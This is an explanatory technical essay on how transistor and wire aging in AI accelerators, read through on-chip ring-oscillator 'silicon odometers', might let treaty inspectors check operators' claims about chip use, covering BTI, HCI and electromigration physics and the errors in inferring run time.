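# Chip aging and silicon odometers as evidence of how much AI accelerators have been used

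## How chips wear, and why an inspector might want to read it

Chip aging is the gradual wear of a chip's transistors and wires as it runs. Over years, the transistors switch more slowly, the wires gain resistance, and eventually some part fails. A silicon odometer is a small circuit on the chip that measures how much the transistors have slowed. AI accelerators, such as data-center GPUs and Google's TPUs, are the chips that do the arithmetic for training and running AI models. They age like any other chip, so their wear may be evidence of how much they have been used.

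Inspectors are the people most likely to want evidence of how much a chip has been used. Suppose two governments have agreed to limit AI training, and an inspector arrives at a data center in October to check how it was used between March and August. The operator says that four thousand of the accelerators sat idle the whole time and that the rest ran only permitted work. The logs match this account, but the operator had sole control of the machines during those months and could have altered them. The inspector therefore needs to know whether the chips themselves carry physical evidence that can be checked against the operator's account.

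Existing proposals for policing AI agreements could leave inspectors with chips that have no reliable record of use. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that an accelerator's firmware should occasionally save a trace of the model in its memory, and that inspectors should later read those traces on a random sample of chips. Shavit grants that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat the mechanisms that protect the firmware from tampering, and counts on inspectors to spot the physical damage that most such attacks cause. Some chips would also have to go without logging, and so have no trace to read, because nobody could reliably tell a large training run from, say, a climate simulation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which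 operators must power off any accelerators whose use inspectors cannot verify, with continual checks that they stay off. If those checks lapsed for two months, inspectors would want to know whether the accelerators had run during that time.

### What wears out

A transistor in a digital chip is a switch. Its channel can carry current between two terminals, the source and the drain, and a third terminal, the gate, controls whether it does. A very thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. Voltage on the gate creates an electric field across that layer, and the channel conducts once the voltage passes a value called the threshold voltage.

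A few transistors together make a logic gate (unrelated to the gate of a transistor), which takes in a bit or two and puts one out. Its delay is the time its transistors need to charge the wire that leads to the next logic gate. If the threshold voltage rises while the supply voltage stays the same, the transistors pass less current, so the wire takes longer to charge and the delay grows.

A signal has to pass through a long chain of logic gates within one tick of the chip's clock, and if it arrives late, the chip gives a wrong answer. Chipmakers therefore set the clock slower than a new chip could manage. The spare time, called a guard band, absorbs the delay that aging adds, so users rarely notice that a chip has aged. An inspector would probably learn nothing from a benchmark either, because until the guard band is used up, an old chip at its rated clock does the same calculations at the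 same speed as a new one. Detecting wear before then requires measuring the signal delay itself.

Bias temperature instability (BTI) is usually the mechanism that engineers worry about most. Holding a voltage on a transistor's gate traps charge in the insulating layer and creates defects where that layer meets the silicon, which raises the threshold voltage. This can happen even when no current flows, as John Keane and Chris Kim explain in IEEE Spectrum's *Transistor Aging*. *Long-Term and Short-Term Transistor Aging in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) names voltage, temperature and duty cycle (the share of time a transistor spends under stress) as factors that speed it up. Part of the damage reverses when the voltage is removed, which engineers call recovery. Keane and Kim say much of this recovery happens within a few tens of microseconds, so an inspector arriving later could measure only the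 damage that remains.

BTI is an awkward measure of use because an accelerator that is switched on but idle still has voltage on many of its gates. In their review *Extending Silicon Lifetime*, Babu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report that the threshold shift is largest when the stress is constant. So if a chip idles in one fixed state, some of its transistors may age steadily while neighbors that are off barely age.

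Hot-carrier injection (HCI) does need current. As a transistor switches, charge carriers accelerate along the channel, and a few gain enough energy to leave it and lodge in the insulating layer or damage its boundary. This also raises the threshold voltage, but Babu and colleagues describe the change as permanent. Because the damage happens during switching, HCI tracks how busy the circuit was, which makes it the more interesting of the two mechanisms for an inspector. Both mechanisms slow the transistor, so a plain delay measurement can't distinguish them, but Keane and Kim's group built an odometer that measures them separately.

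Electromigration (EM) affects a chip's wires. A dense current of electrons knocks metal atoms loose and carries them along, so the copper or aluminum thins out upstream and piles up downstream. EM can be measured by the rise in resistance where the wire has thinned. In the worst case, the wire breaks, or the piled-up metal touches a neighboring wire and shorts it. Higher current density and temperature speed up the process. Chips also wear through oxide breakdown, or time-dependent dielectric breakdown (TDDB), in which defects in the insulating layer join up until current leaks through it.

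Heat speeds up all of these aging mechanisms, and it is rarely even across a chip. Grinshpun, Ramadan and Gabbay (2026), in *Asymmetric Transistor Aging Under Thermal Gradients*, simulated circuits in a 16-nanometer process (the number labels a manufacturing generation) and found that realistic temperature differences within one chip could age its transistors unequally enough to cause timing errors. The result comes from simulation and covers only BTI, but it suggests that a sensor in a cool corner may badly understate the wear in the circuits that did the arithmetic. A chip that idled in a hot room might also give the same reading as one that worked in a cold room.

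### Reading the wear

The usual instrument is a ring oscillator, which is an odd number of inverters connected in a loop. An inverter is the simplest logic gate, and it turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Because the number of inverters is odd, the signal comes back from each trip around the loop as the opposite of what it was, so it keeps flipping at a frequency that depends on how fast the transistors switch. For example, in a ring of 101 inverters with a delay of 10 picoseconds each, one trip takes 1.01 nanoseconds and a full cycle takes two trips, so the ring runs at about 495 megahertz. If every inverter slows by 1%, the frequency drops to about 490 megahertz. Digital circuits are good at counting cycles, so a chip can measure a tiny change in threshold voltage without a laboratory probe.

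A silicon odometer usually has two of these rings side by side. The stressed oscillator ages with the chip, while the reference oscillator stays off except during measurement and so ages very little. The reading is the difference between their frequencies. On purpose-built test chips, Keane and Kim's design detects changes in switching time as small as one part in 10,000, in less than a microsecond. Drifts in temperature and supply voltage have little effect on its reading, since they shift both frequencies by about the same amount.

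A reading precise to one part in 10,000 may still be a poor guide to past use, partly because no two rings start out equal. Manufacturing leaves small random differences between transistors with identical layouts and larger ones between chips from different batches, which are together called process variation. A ring that runs 1% slow may have aged, or it may have left the factory that way. *Systematic Unsupervised Recycled Field-Programmable Gate Array Detection* (2022), a study of ways to spot used chips, attributes the limited accuracy of an earlier method, which fed raw oscillator frequencies into a sorting algorithm, to process variation.

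The obvious remedy is to measure each chip when it is new and compare later readings against that baseline. People who buy chips on the open market seldom have one. *Learning Assisted Side Channel Delay Test for Detection of Recycled ICs* (2020) addresses the case of a buyer who has no known-new "golden" chip for comparison. An inspector might have a baseline if somebody measures each accelerator before installation and keeps the result where the operator cannot tamper with it. Accelerators already in racks would lack one unless their manufacturers kept equivalent measurements.

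### Four different questions

"How much has this chip been used?" sounds like one question, but it covers at least four, and they differ a great deal in difficulty:

1. Has anyone used the chip at all?
2. How long has it had power? (its power-on time)
3. How much computing did it do in that time? (its utilization)
4. What did it compute?

The easiest question to settle is whether a chip has been used at all. *Silicon Dating* (2020) reports, from earlier work, that ring-oscillator systems identify used chips with more than 99% accuracy within a month of moderate use. Those systems mostly target FPGAs, chips whose logic the buyer can reconfigure. Such a test would be valuable for an accelerator that supposedly never left its crate. But most accelerators in a data center are admitted to have been used, and for them the useful question is whether the chip has aged since someone last measured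 it.

Power-on time and utilization are hard to tell apart by measuring wear. Kraak, Taouil and colleagues (2018), in *Device Aging*, simulated a one-kilobyte memory in a 14-nanometer process after three years at 85°C. Reads and writes took up 20% of cycles in the light workload and 80% in the heavy one, with the rest idle. Near the worst case, the address decoder, which selects the row to read, slowed by about 6.9% under light use and 9.2% under heavy use, so four times the activity caused only a third more slowing. Because most of the slowing occurred under either workload, a reading of 8% could mean moderate activity for three years, heavy activity for less time, or light activity somewhere warmer. The simulation covered only BTI. Including HCI would presumably widen the gap between busy and idle chips, but the gap would have to be much wider before utilization became easy to read.

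Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, contrasts data centers with nuclear plants, where inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. In a data center they would find "no physical traces distinguishing between permitted and prohibited computations." That is very nearly right, though stored data does leave a faint mark. In the simulation by Kraak and colleagues, memory cells that always held a zero aged somewhat more than cells that held zeros and ones equally (about 5.1% against 4.6%, under light use). But the mark reflects an average over three years, and it is hard to see how anyone could use it to tell whether the chip had trained a forbidden model. This is difficult even with live measurements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that researchers have classified workloads successfully from signals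 such as power draw, but never against an operator who was trying to fool them.

The other three questions can still be useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking the work that operators declare from making sure that known data centers do no undeclared work. Wear could help with the second task even if inspectors don't know what the chips computed. If an operator says that a chip was off all summer, evidence that it ran is enough to show undeclared work.

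### Where the measurements come from

Engineers developed these techniques to help set a chip's guard band, the margin left in its clock speed to allow for transistors slowing with age, rather than to support inspections. Traditionally, they measured this slowing by touching microscopic probes to one transistor at a time, with equipment that can cost tens of millions of dollars. They raised the voltage or temperature to produce years of wear in hours or days, then extrapolated back to normal conditions. Ring oscillators and odometers made those experiments faster. *Silicon Odometers* (2014), a review of several test chips, looks ahead to collecting data from systems in the field and eventually to processors that compensate for their own aging.

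The second source is the trade in fake parts. Recyclers pull old chips off discarded circuit boards, clean them and sell them as new. In *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits* (2014), Guin, Huang and colleagues attribute more than 80% of reported counterfeiting incidents to recycled chips and chips with false markings. One defense they describe compares the frequencies of two ring oscillators, one stressed and one kept as a reference, to estimate roughly how long the chip has been in use. Another uses a counter that records clock cycles or signal activity and writes the total into memory that nobody can erase. The counter does not rely on aging and is unaffected by process variation, but it works only if the designer included one, and the inspector must again trust a log, though one that is harder to alter.

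Checking an AI operator's declarations would borrow methods from reliability engineering and the detection of recycled chips, but neither closely matches the inspector's problem. Reliability engineers use a chip's known voltage and temperature history to predict damage, while an inspector would have to infer the history from the damage. A buyer of spare parts mostly needs to know whether a chip has been used, and the adversary is a recycler working on thin margins. An inspector needs to know how much the chip has been used, and may face a government that can afford to experiment on its own chips first. The necessary hardware may also be missing, as *Silicon Dating* reports no known systems in use that included aging-detection circuits.

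## What the physics predicts, and how far it can be run backwards

Reliability engineers have an equation for each way a chip wears, which gives the damage for a known voltage, temperature and time. The equation is easy to solve for time instead, but small errors in the measured damage, or in the assumed voltage and temperature, cause large errors in the calculated time.

### How BTI grows

For BTI, the damage done by gate voltage, engineers mostly use a formula of this kind:

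shift = A × g(T) × h(V) × t^n

The shift is the rise in threshold voltage, t is the time under stress, and A is a constant that depends on the manufacturing process. The functions g and h give the effects of temperature and voltage, respectively. The exponent n sets the shape of the curve. *A Built-In BTI Monitor for Long-Term Data Collection in IBM Microprocessors* (Lu and Jenkins, 2012) gives its theoretical value as about 0.16. With an exponent that small, most of the wear comes early. A chip gains 39% of its first year's shift on the first day, and each later doubling of the time under stress increases the shift by about 12%.

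*Reliability of scaled Metal Gate / High-K CMOS devices* (Kerber, 2024), a lecture based on measurements at AMD and GlobalFoundries, gives typical values for the other terms. The shift grows as the voltage raised to a power between 3.5 and 6 in p-type transistors, the half of a chip's transistors that BTI affects most in newer processes. It grows with temperature as exp(−E/kT), where T is the temperature in kelvin, k is Boltzmann's constant and E, the activation energy, is 0.1 to 0.2 electronvolts. Kerber gives 0.15 to 0.25 as the usual range for n.

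An odometer measures frequency, so another formula is needed to relate the shift in threshold voltage to frequency. *Aging-aware CPU Core Management for Embodied Carbon Amortization in Cloud LLM Inference* (Hewage, Ilager and colleagues, 2025) models the fractional loss of frequency as the shift divided by the gap between the supply voltage and the threshold voltage. If the supply is 0.9 volts and the threshold is 0.3 volts, a shift of 30 millivolts slows the circuit by 5%.

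Physicists disagree about why BTI follows this curve. In the older theory, reaction-diffusion, the gate voltage breaks bonds between silicon and hydrogen where the channel meets the insulating layer, and each broken bond leaves a defect that can hold charge. The freed hydrogen forms molecules, which slowly diffuse into the gate. This diffusion determines how fast the damage accumulates, and the equations for it give n = 1/6. When the voltage is turned off, some of the hydrogen returns and repairs bonds.

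The rival theory, charge trapping, attributes the shift to defects in the insulating layer that capture charge under voltage and release it afterwards. Typical capture times differ enormously between defects, so the shift keeps growing as slower and slower defects fill. Sengupta and Sapatnekar's *Predicting Circuit Aging Using Ring Oscillators* gives the law for each theory: t^(1/6) for reaction-diffusion, and a constant plus log(1 + Ct) for charge trapping, where C is another constant of the process.

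Grasser, Rott and colleagues (2014), in *NBTI in Nanoscale MOSFETs*, found a way to test the theories against each other. They used transistors from a 120-nanometer process that were small enough to contain only a countable number of defects. When such a transistor recovers, its threshold voltage falls in visible steps, one for each defect. The team stressed and rested the same transistors a hundred times over, for up to 1,000 seconds each way, and recorded when each step came. If diffusion set the pace, all the defects would behave alike, and the steps would come later after a longer stress. If every defect had its own fixed rate, its steps would cluster around the same time however long the stress lasted. The measurements fitted fixed rates, and Grasser and colleagues concluded that hydrogen diffusion is unlikely to be what limits the damage. (Even to reproduce the 1/6 exponent, their diffusion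 model needed hydrogen to travel more than a micrometer into a gate that was 0.15 micrometers thick.)

Measurements still support the exponent. Grasser and colleagues measured 1/6 in both large and small transistors, and a fit to data from IBM's servers over 500 days of service gave 0.174. But an inspector may need to extrapolate the curve to five years or more, and the theory that used to justify doing so now looks wrong. The power law and the logarithmic law also diverge at long times, because each doubling of the time adds a fixed amount of degradation under the logarithmic law but a growing amount under the power law.

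### What remains after recovery

An inspector can measure only the shift that remains at the time of measurement. In the reaction-diffusion theory, the remaining fraction is roughly 1/(1 + √(r/s)), where r is the time at rest and s is the time under stress, so half the damage would be gone once the chip had rested for as long as it had run.

Real recovery is slower than the formula predicts. In *A Ring-Oscillator-Based Degradation Monitor Concept with Tamper Detection Capability*, Diaz-Fortuny, Saraza-Canflanca and colleagues heavily stressed 28-nanometer ring oscillators for 3,000 seconds, then left them at room temperature for 36 hours. The oscillators with BTI damage alone kept about 81% of their slowing, compared with 13% under the formula.

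Grasser and colleagues, like Kerber, describe recovery as roughly logarithmic, meaning that each tenfold increase in resting time removes about the same amount of the degradation. From one microsecond to one second is six tenfold steps, and from one second to a month is slightly more than six, so the month removes about as much as the first second did. Whether a chip has rested for one month or two therefore makes little difference, which helps an inspector who comes late. Whether it has rested at all matters much more, so the inspector should let every chip rest for the same period before measuring it.

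The permanent part of the damage is the best evidence, because an operator can't remove it just by turning the chip off and waiting. This favors HCI, the damage done by switching, as evidence. *Aging Aware Adaptive Voltage Scaling for Reliable and Efficient AI Accelerators* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models HCI as having no recovery at all. However, the damage is only permanent at ordinary temperatures, and both kinds of damage recover in an oven.

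### The laws for switching and for current

HCI also follows a power law, but with a larger exponent than BTI. Babu and colleagues give a range of 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the process. Kerber reports exponents of 0.14 for BTI and 0.4 for HCI in older ring oscillators. HCI damage therefore starts smaller than BTI damage and catches up over time.

The time in the HCI law is not the time on the clock, because a transistor takes HCI damage only while it switches. Xie and colleagues calculate the stress time as

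stress time = total time × toggle rate × (transition time ÷ clock period)

with a correction for the way the voltage changes during each transition. The toggle rate is the share of clock cycles in which the transistor switches. They simulated a 14-nanometer accelerator, a grid of multipliers like the ones in Google's TPUs, as it ran a neural network. Most logic gates along a typical slow path toggled in only 0.6% to 0.9% of cycles. A transition takes less than one cycle, so in ten years such a transistor spends about a month at most under HCI stress.

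In simulations at constant voltage, ten years of use shifted the threshold voltage of p-type transistors by 18 millivolts from HCI and 55 from BTI. The n-type transistors shifted by 46 millivolts, all from HCI, because Xie and colleagues treated BTI as negligible in them. If that is right, an oscillator whose speed depended mainly on its n-type transistors might measure switching fairly cleanly. No measurement on a real accelerator supports this yet, and Kerber sees HCI in ring oscillators only after long stress at high voltage with the chip relatively cool. The two findings may be compatible. If BTI grows with time to the power 0.16 and HCI to the power 0.4, the ratio of HCI to BTI rises about sevenfold between a one-day test and the end of a ten-year life, so a short test could easily miss HCI.

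Electromigration (EM), the wear in a chip's wires, has a different sort of law. Black's equation gives the average time until a wire fails:

time to failure = A ÷ J^p × exp(E/kT)

Here J is the current density. For copper, Babu and colleagues put p between 1 and 2 and the activation energy E between 0.8 and 1.2 electronvolts, so doubling the current shortens a wire's life by a factor of two to four.

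*Detection of Counterfeited ICs Via On-Chip Sensor and Post-Fabrication Authentication Policy* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2019) proposes using this as a clock. The chip would carry wires under constant current, sized to fail after chosen periods, such as one year or ten. A wire would count as failed when its resistance had risen by 10%. In the paper's simulation of one-year wires, a single wire came within 5% of the average lifetime 89% of the time, and a group of six did so 99% of the time. Those figures depend on how much variation between wires was assumed, and they require the temperature to be known. Each group shows only whether it has failed, so a sensor would need many groups to place the chip's age between two values.

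### Solving for time

If the voltage and temperature are known and constant, their terms can go into A, and the BTI law turns round into

t = (shift ÷ A)^(1/n)

With n = 0.16, 1/n is 6.25. For small errors, this means that a relative error in the shift becomes a relative error about six times as large in the time. A reading that is 5% too high overstates the time by 36%, and one that is 5% too low understates it by 27%. The same weakness appears from the other side when two chips differ in use by a factor of two, because their shifts then differ by only 12%. A larger exponent makes the problem milder:

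| Exponent n | Source of the value | Rise in shift when use doubles | Error in time if the shift reads 5% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | BTI, reaction-diffusion theory (Lu and Jenkins) | 12% | 36% |
| 0.25 | BTI, 14-nanometer ring oscillators (Kerber) | 19% | 22% |
| 0.4 | HCI, older ring oscillators (Kerber) | 32% | 13% |
| 0.7 | HCI, top of the published range (Babu and colleagues) | 62% | 7% |

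Even the best of these error estimates holds only if the inspector has the right law. If BTI is logarithmic, the multiplier is about log(1 + Ct) (a natural logarithm, leaving the added constant aside), and it rises as the chip ages. If trapping is well under way within an hour, C is at least one per hour, and the multiplier after a year is at least nine, compared with six under the power law.

Recovery adds to the error. If 10% of the shift has disappeared and the inspector doesn't allow for it, the BTI law with n = 0.16 gives only 52% of the true time.

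An old chip is on the flat part of the curve, where its frequency changes little with further use. Kim and colleagues simulated a five-stage ring oscillator over ten years and found that late in its life a 1% difference in frequency could correspond to about 30 months of use. They would therefore use the oscillator to measure only short periods of use, and the wires to measure long ones.

The constant A is another source of error, because an inspector probably couldn't look it up. Lu and Jenkins expect a transistor's current to fall by a few percent in five to ten years of normal use. Hewage and colleagues set the constant in their model so that a 22-nanometer processor slows by 30% in ten years in the worst case. These figures describe different quantities on different processes, but an inspector who based A on the wrong one would badly misjudge how long a chip had been used. The manufacturer's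 own model may not be accurate enough either. Sangani, Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues, in *Modeling Analysis of BTI-driven degradation of a Ring Oscillator*, compared a foundry's commercial aging model with measurements on its 28-nanometer transistors, and the match got worse as the stress time increased from 1 second to 100. For ring oscillators that were switching, the model overstated the slowing, probably because it leaves out recovery. The tests used up to about twice the normal voltage, so the model may be more accurate in normal use. Still, an inspector would want to calibrate A on chips of the same type, which means aging some of them under controlled conditions.

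Then there is the question of when the clock started. Manufacturers often run new chips hot and at high voltage for a while to weed out weak ones (engineers call this burn-in), so a chip has already aged before anyone can record its baseline. Lu and Jenkins handle this by measuring the increase since the baseline:

increase = B × (t + t₀)^n − B × t₀^n

B is A with the voltage and temperature terms included, and t₀ is the amount of normal use that would have done the same damage as the burn-in. An inspector who ignored t₀ would greatly underestimate how much a chip had been used. If n = 0.16 and t₀ is three months, as Sengupta and Sapatnekar assume in their simulations, a chip that runs for a year after its baseline shows the same increase as a brand-new chip after about an hour. The inspector could try to estimate t₀ by fitting the formula to a series of readings, but Lu and Jenkins warn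 that very different combinations of B, n and t₀ fit the same data well. It would be safer to take some measurements before burn-in, which only the manufacturer can do.

### How voltage and temperature pass for months of use

The analysis so far assumes that the voltage and temperature are known. If they aren't, the inspector has to guess h(V) and g(T), and the exponent 1/n magnifies the errors in those guesses as well.

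In Kerber, for example, a single set of accelerated tests on 14-nanometer ring oscillators gives both exponents, 0.25 for time and 7.5 for voltage. With these exponents, the inspector's calculated run time varies as the voltage to the power 7.5 ÷ 0.25, or 30. A chip that ran for 12 months at a voltage 1% higher than the inspector assumed would appear to have run for 16 months. If the voltage were 5% higher, the chip would appear to have run for more than four years.

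Errors in the assumed temperature matter slightly less. Going from 60°C to 70°C raises the BTI shift by 11% if the activation energy is 0.1 electronvolts and by 22% if it is 0.2. With time exponents between 0.16 and 0.25, a year at the higher temperature would produce the same shift as 18 months to three and a half years at the lower one. EM is also sensitive to temperature. By Black's equation, the same increase shortens a copper wire's life by a factor of 2.3 to 3.4.

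Differences of this size occur in practice. Lu and Jenkins compared two IBM servers of the same model that differed by about 80 millivolts and 13°C, partly because IBM tunes each chip's voltage to compensate for process variation. If the supply was around one volt, the voltage difference alone would make one server look about ten times as old as the other, based on the exponents for the 14-nanometer oscillators.

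Some chips also use adaptive voltage scaling, in which an on-chip controller raises the supply voltage slightly whenever aging has made the circuit too slow. The higher voltage then speeds up the aging. In simulations by Xie and colleagues, this raised the ten-year BTI shift in p-type transistors from 55 to 82 millivolts. An inspector who assumed the original voltage throughout would overstate the time by a factor of five to twelve, depending on n. On such a chip, the present voltage setting is a rough measure of wear, but the operator may be able to change it.

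A good record of voltage and temperature is therefore nearly as valuable as the odometer. Such records usually come from the operator, whose account the inspector is trying to check. Bounds may be easier to get than exact values. For instance, if the cooling system can't bring the chips below 50°C, a given shift implies a maximum time under voltage, whatever the logs contain.

### What each mechanism counts

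Real chips don't run under constant conditions, and Hewage and colleagues use a formula that adds up periods with different ones. It converts the existing shift into the time that would have produced it under the new conditions, adds the length of the new period, and works out the shift again. After some rearranging, this comes to a simple sum:

shift^(1/n) = a₁t₁ + a₂t₂ + a₃t₃ + …

Each t is the length of a period, and each a is a weight that depends on the voltage, temperature and duty cycle during that period. BTI is thus a count of hours under voltage, with hot or high-voltage hours weighted more heavily. The order of the periods doesn't affect the total, so one reading at the end of the year can't show whether the chip ran in spring or autumn. An inspector who wants to know about the summer needs readings at its start and end.

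BTI gives very little information about how much computing a chip has done. It depends on the duty cycle, the share of time under stress. Kerber reports that it doesn't depend on how often the voltage switches, from once in ten seconds up to three billion times a second. In the accelerator that Xie and colleagues simulated, most logic gates on a typical slow path had a duty cycle between 0.4 and 0.6 while the accelerator ran a neural network.

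Measurements at different duty cycles show how fast a chip can age while it idles in one fixed state. Kerber finds that p-type transistors stressed half of the time show only 40% to 60% of the shift that constant stress produces. If the figure is 50% and n is 0.16, a year of constant switching does no more BTI damage than five days stuck in one state. With n = 0.25, the equivalent is about three weeks. The formula from Babu and colleagues gives 78% of the shift at half duty, which makes the year equivalent to about 80 days. The sources disagree about the size of the effect, and a busy chip also runs hotter, which speeds up its aging. But some transistors in an idle chip with its power on may age faster than those in a busy chip.

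Hewage and colleagues modeled the processor cores in servers that run language models. In their model, a core that is awake but has no task keeps aging, while one in deep idle, with its clock and power off, stops aging. A low BTI reading is therefore decent evidence that a chip had no power. A high reading shows that the chip had power for a long time or was hot, but it does not show whether the chip did any work.

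HCI wear accumulates with each transition, so it tracks utilization much more closely, though it also depends on the voltage and on which circuits a program toggles. EM wear accumulates with current, and faster at higher temperatures. The wires that bring power to the arithmetic units carry more current when those units are busy, so their wear should also track utilization, although nobody seems to have proposed using it to measure utilization. The sensor wires that Kim and colleagues designed carry a constant current whenever the chip is on, so they measure power-on time.

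The same choice applies to oscillators. In the IBM monitor, the stressed ring runs whenever the chip has power, so its HCI damage depends on power-on time, even though HCI is caused by switching. To measure utilization, the ring would have to switch only when the neighboring arithmetic units do.

### Reading two mechanisms together

The same shift can result from a long time in mild conditions or a short time in harsh ones. Measuring the shifts from two aging mechanisms can, in principle, distinguish these cases if the mechanisms respond differently to time and to the conditions.

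Suppose a chip has one oscillator that ages only by BTI, with n = 0.16, and another from which the inspector can extract the HCI damage, with n = 0.4. Suppose also that both kinds of damage grow equally fast with voltage. Dividing the HCI shift by the BTI shift then cancels the voltage, so the inspector doesn't need to know it, and the ratio grows as t^0.24. Doubling the time raises the ratio by 18%, and a 5% error in the ratio causes a 23% error in the estimated time, which is smaller than the error from using BTI alone.

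More generally, if the BTI shift grows as voltage to the power m₁ and time to the power n₁, and the HCI shift grows as voltage to the power m₂ and time to the power n₂, combining them to cancel voltage leaves a quantity that grows as time to the power n₂ − n₁m₂/m₁. Estimating time from this quantity multiplies measurement errors by about one over that exponent. If HCI's time and voltage exponents were both larger than BTI's by the same factor, the combined exponent would be zero, and the second oscillator would add no information.

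Keane and Kim's group has designed oscillators of this kind. *An All-In-One Silicon Odometer for Separately Monitoring HCI, BTI, and TDDB* describes the design and presents measurements from a 65-nanometer chip, on which one stressed ring ages by both HCI and BTI and its partner by BTI alone. Sangani and colleagues separated the two mechanisms by stopping the oscillation, which leaves the ring under voltage with almost no current. When their rings oscillated, BTI still dominated, but the simulated share of HCI grew with time. Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues propose using such a pair to work out both the time and the conditions, but concede that the two kinds of damage may not yet differ enough for good accuracy. To increase the difference, they suggest adding capacitance to the switching ring, which increases the current and therefore the HCI damage.

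Two readings still can't determine more than two unknowns, and an inspector may face four: power-on time, utilization, voltage and temperature. Suppose that the HCI ring switches only when the accelerator computes, and that its damage matches the 12 months of work the operator declared. Lu and Jenkins describe HCI as insensitive to temperature, so the inspector accepts that figure. But the BTI shift is 10% higher than 12 months at the declared 60°C should have produced. The chip may have run about six degrees hotter than declared, or it may have run at the declared temperature but been powered for almost 22 months and idle for ten of them. The inspector could distinguish these cases with a trustworthy temperature record. An EM wire would help less, because temperature speeds up BTI and EM by similar factors, so a short hot period and a longer cool one would produce similar readings on both.

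## Laboratory test chips: how a silicon odometer measures aging

An inspector needs a sensitive instrument to notice that a BTI shift is 10% larger than it should be. If the whole shift has slowed a ring oscillator by 1%, the inspector is looking for a 0.1% difference in its frequency. Since 2007, Chris Kim's group at the University of Minnesota has been building odometers that can resolve even smaller differences, at least on test chips. Sensors for catching recycled chips and monitors meant to detect tampering use the same basic pair of ring oscillators as these odometers.

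### Two rings and a beat

*Silicon odometer* (2007) introduced the design, and Kim, Persaud and Kim published a fuller account in 2008. Their test chip, made in a 130-nanometer process, has a stressed ring and a reference ring with the same layout and 105 stages each. With so many stages, random differences between individual transistors largely average out.

To take a reading, the circuit runs both rings at the same supply voltage. A phase comparator, which stores a single bit, samples the output of one ring once per cycle of the other. If the rings ran at exactly the same speed, every sample would fall at the same point in the cycle and give the same bit. Because one ring is slightly slower, the samples drift through its cycle, and the stored bit flips between 0 and 1 at a much lower frequency. This is a beat, like the pulsing of two slightly mistuned guitar strings played together, and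 its frequency is the difference between the two rings' frequencies.

A counter then records how many cycles of the reference ring fit into one beat:

count = reference frequency ÷ (reference frequency − stressed frequency)

A silicon odometer works like two runners on a circular track. A runner who is 1% faster gains a lap every 100 laps, and one who is 2% faster gains a lap every 50.

Suppose the reference runs at 250 megahertz and the stressed ring, when new, at 247.5. The difference is 2.5 megahertz, so the count is 100. If aging then slows the stressed ring by 1%, to about 245 megahertz, the difference grows to almost 5 megahertz and the count drops to about 50. If the circuit had counted only the stressed ring's cycles over the same period, the total would have dropped by only 1%.

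The smallest change that the circuit can register is one count. From 100 to 99, that is a slowdown of 0.01%, but the steps get coarser as the ring ages:

| Slowdown since the baseline | Count | Slowdown per further count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.5% | 67 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.04% |
| 2% | 34 | 0.09% |
| 4% | 20 | 0.25% |

The size of the step relative to the slowdown matters to an inspector because converting slowdown to time with the BTI law multiplies relative errors by about six. With a starting count of 100, one count is at least 4% of the slowdown. Even at 4%, rounding to the nearest count can cause an error of up to 2% in the slowdown, which becomes 12 to 13% in the time. Averaging many readings should reduce this error, as would a second reference ring that ran at nearly the same speed as the aged one.

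Starting with the two rings closer together also makes the steps finer, but only up to a point. As the frequencies converge, the beat takes longer and longer, and the count eventually overflows its register. A later Minnesota design, *A Calibration-Free Synthesizable Odometer Featuring Automatic Frequency Dead Zone Escape* (2022), is meant to get out of this region by itself. ("Synthesizable" means that ordinary design software can lay the circuit out, which would make it easier to add to a commercial chip.)

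The count also doesn't show which ring is faster. If the stressed ring was 1% faster than the reference when it left the factory and has since slowed by 2%, the count is about 100 both then and now. An inspector's baseline should therefore include each ring's frequency as well as the count.

### Why the reading has to be quick

After aging a test ring at high voltage, engineers have to return it to normal voltage to measure how much it has slowed. BTI damage starts to recover as soon as the voltage drops. According to Keane and Kim in IEEE Spectrum, a conventional measurement takes a large fraction of a second, by which time most of the BTI effect has gone.

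Even a perfect counter would need 10,000 cycles to detect a change of 0.01% by plain counting, which takes 40 microseconds at 250 megahertz. That is slow, given that the fast part of recovery takes only a few tens of microseconds. By contrast, one beat of 100 cycles takes 0.4 microseconds, and the whole measurement in the 2008 design took about 2 microseconds, with a stated resolution of 0.02%.

A slower instrument would have missed much of the ring's slowdown. After 1,730 seconds (about half an hour) of stress, the ring had slowed by 0.238%, but 90.5% of that loss disappeared during the first rest. The remaining slowdown, about 0.023%, was barely more than the smallest change the circuit could resolve.

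The speed of the instrument doesn't help an inspector who arrives after the operator has turned the chip off. If the inspector applied the BTI law, with an exponent of 0.16, to the remaining slowdown in the 2008 figures and didn't allow for recovery, they would estimate that the half hour of stress had lasted less than a millisecond.

But that experiment is probably a poor guide to a chip that has run for a year. The 28-nanometer rings that Diaz-Fortuny and colleagues tested kept most of the slowing that BTI caused. *Characterization of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuit Reliability Issues Using On-Chip Monitors* (Park, 2020) reports that stressed 65-nanometer clock circuits did not fully recover on their own either, because some of the HCI and BTI damage was permanent. The processes, stresses and rest periods all differed, so nobody can apply a recovery figure from one experiment to an accelerator.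 The accelerator's figure would have to come from chips of the same type, aged at realistic voltages for much longer than half an hour.

Recovery could help show whether a chip ran very recently. Suppose an operator says that an accelerator has been off for two months. If so, its odometer reading should barely change over the next hour, because recovery is roughly logarithmic in time. If the chip had been running until a minute before the inspector came, its resting time would grow about sixtyfold in that hour, and the stressed ring should speed up measurably. An operator could defeat this test by turning the chip off a week before the inspection, which would remove nearly all of the effect.

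### What the reference ring cancels

Comparing two rings on the same chip cancels most of the effect of temperature and voltage drift during a reading, but it doesn't correct for how temperature and voltage affected the stressed ring's aging over the preceding months.

Satapathy (2014), in *A Revolving Reference Odometer Circuit for BTI-Induced Frequency Fluctuation Measurements*, measured both effects on a 65-nanometer chip, taking the first reading one microsecond after each change in supply voltage. In tests lasting about a second, BTI slowed the rings about twice as much at 80°C as at 25°C. That implies an activation energy of about 0.11 electronvolts, near the bottom of the range that Kerber gives.

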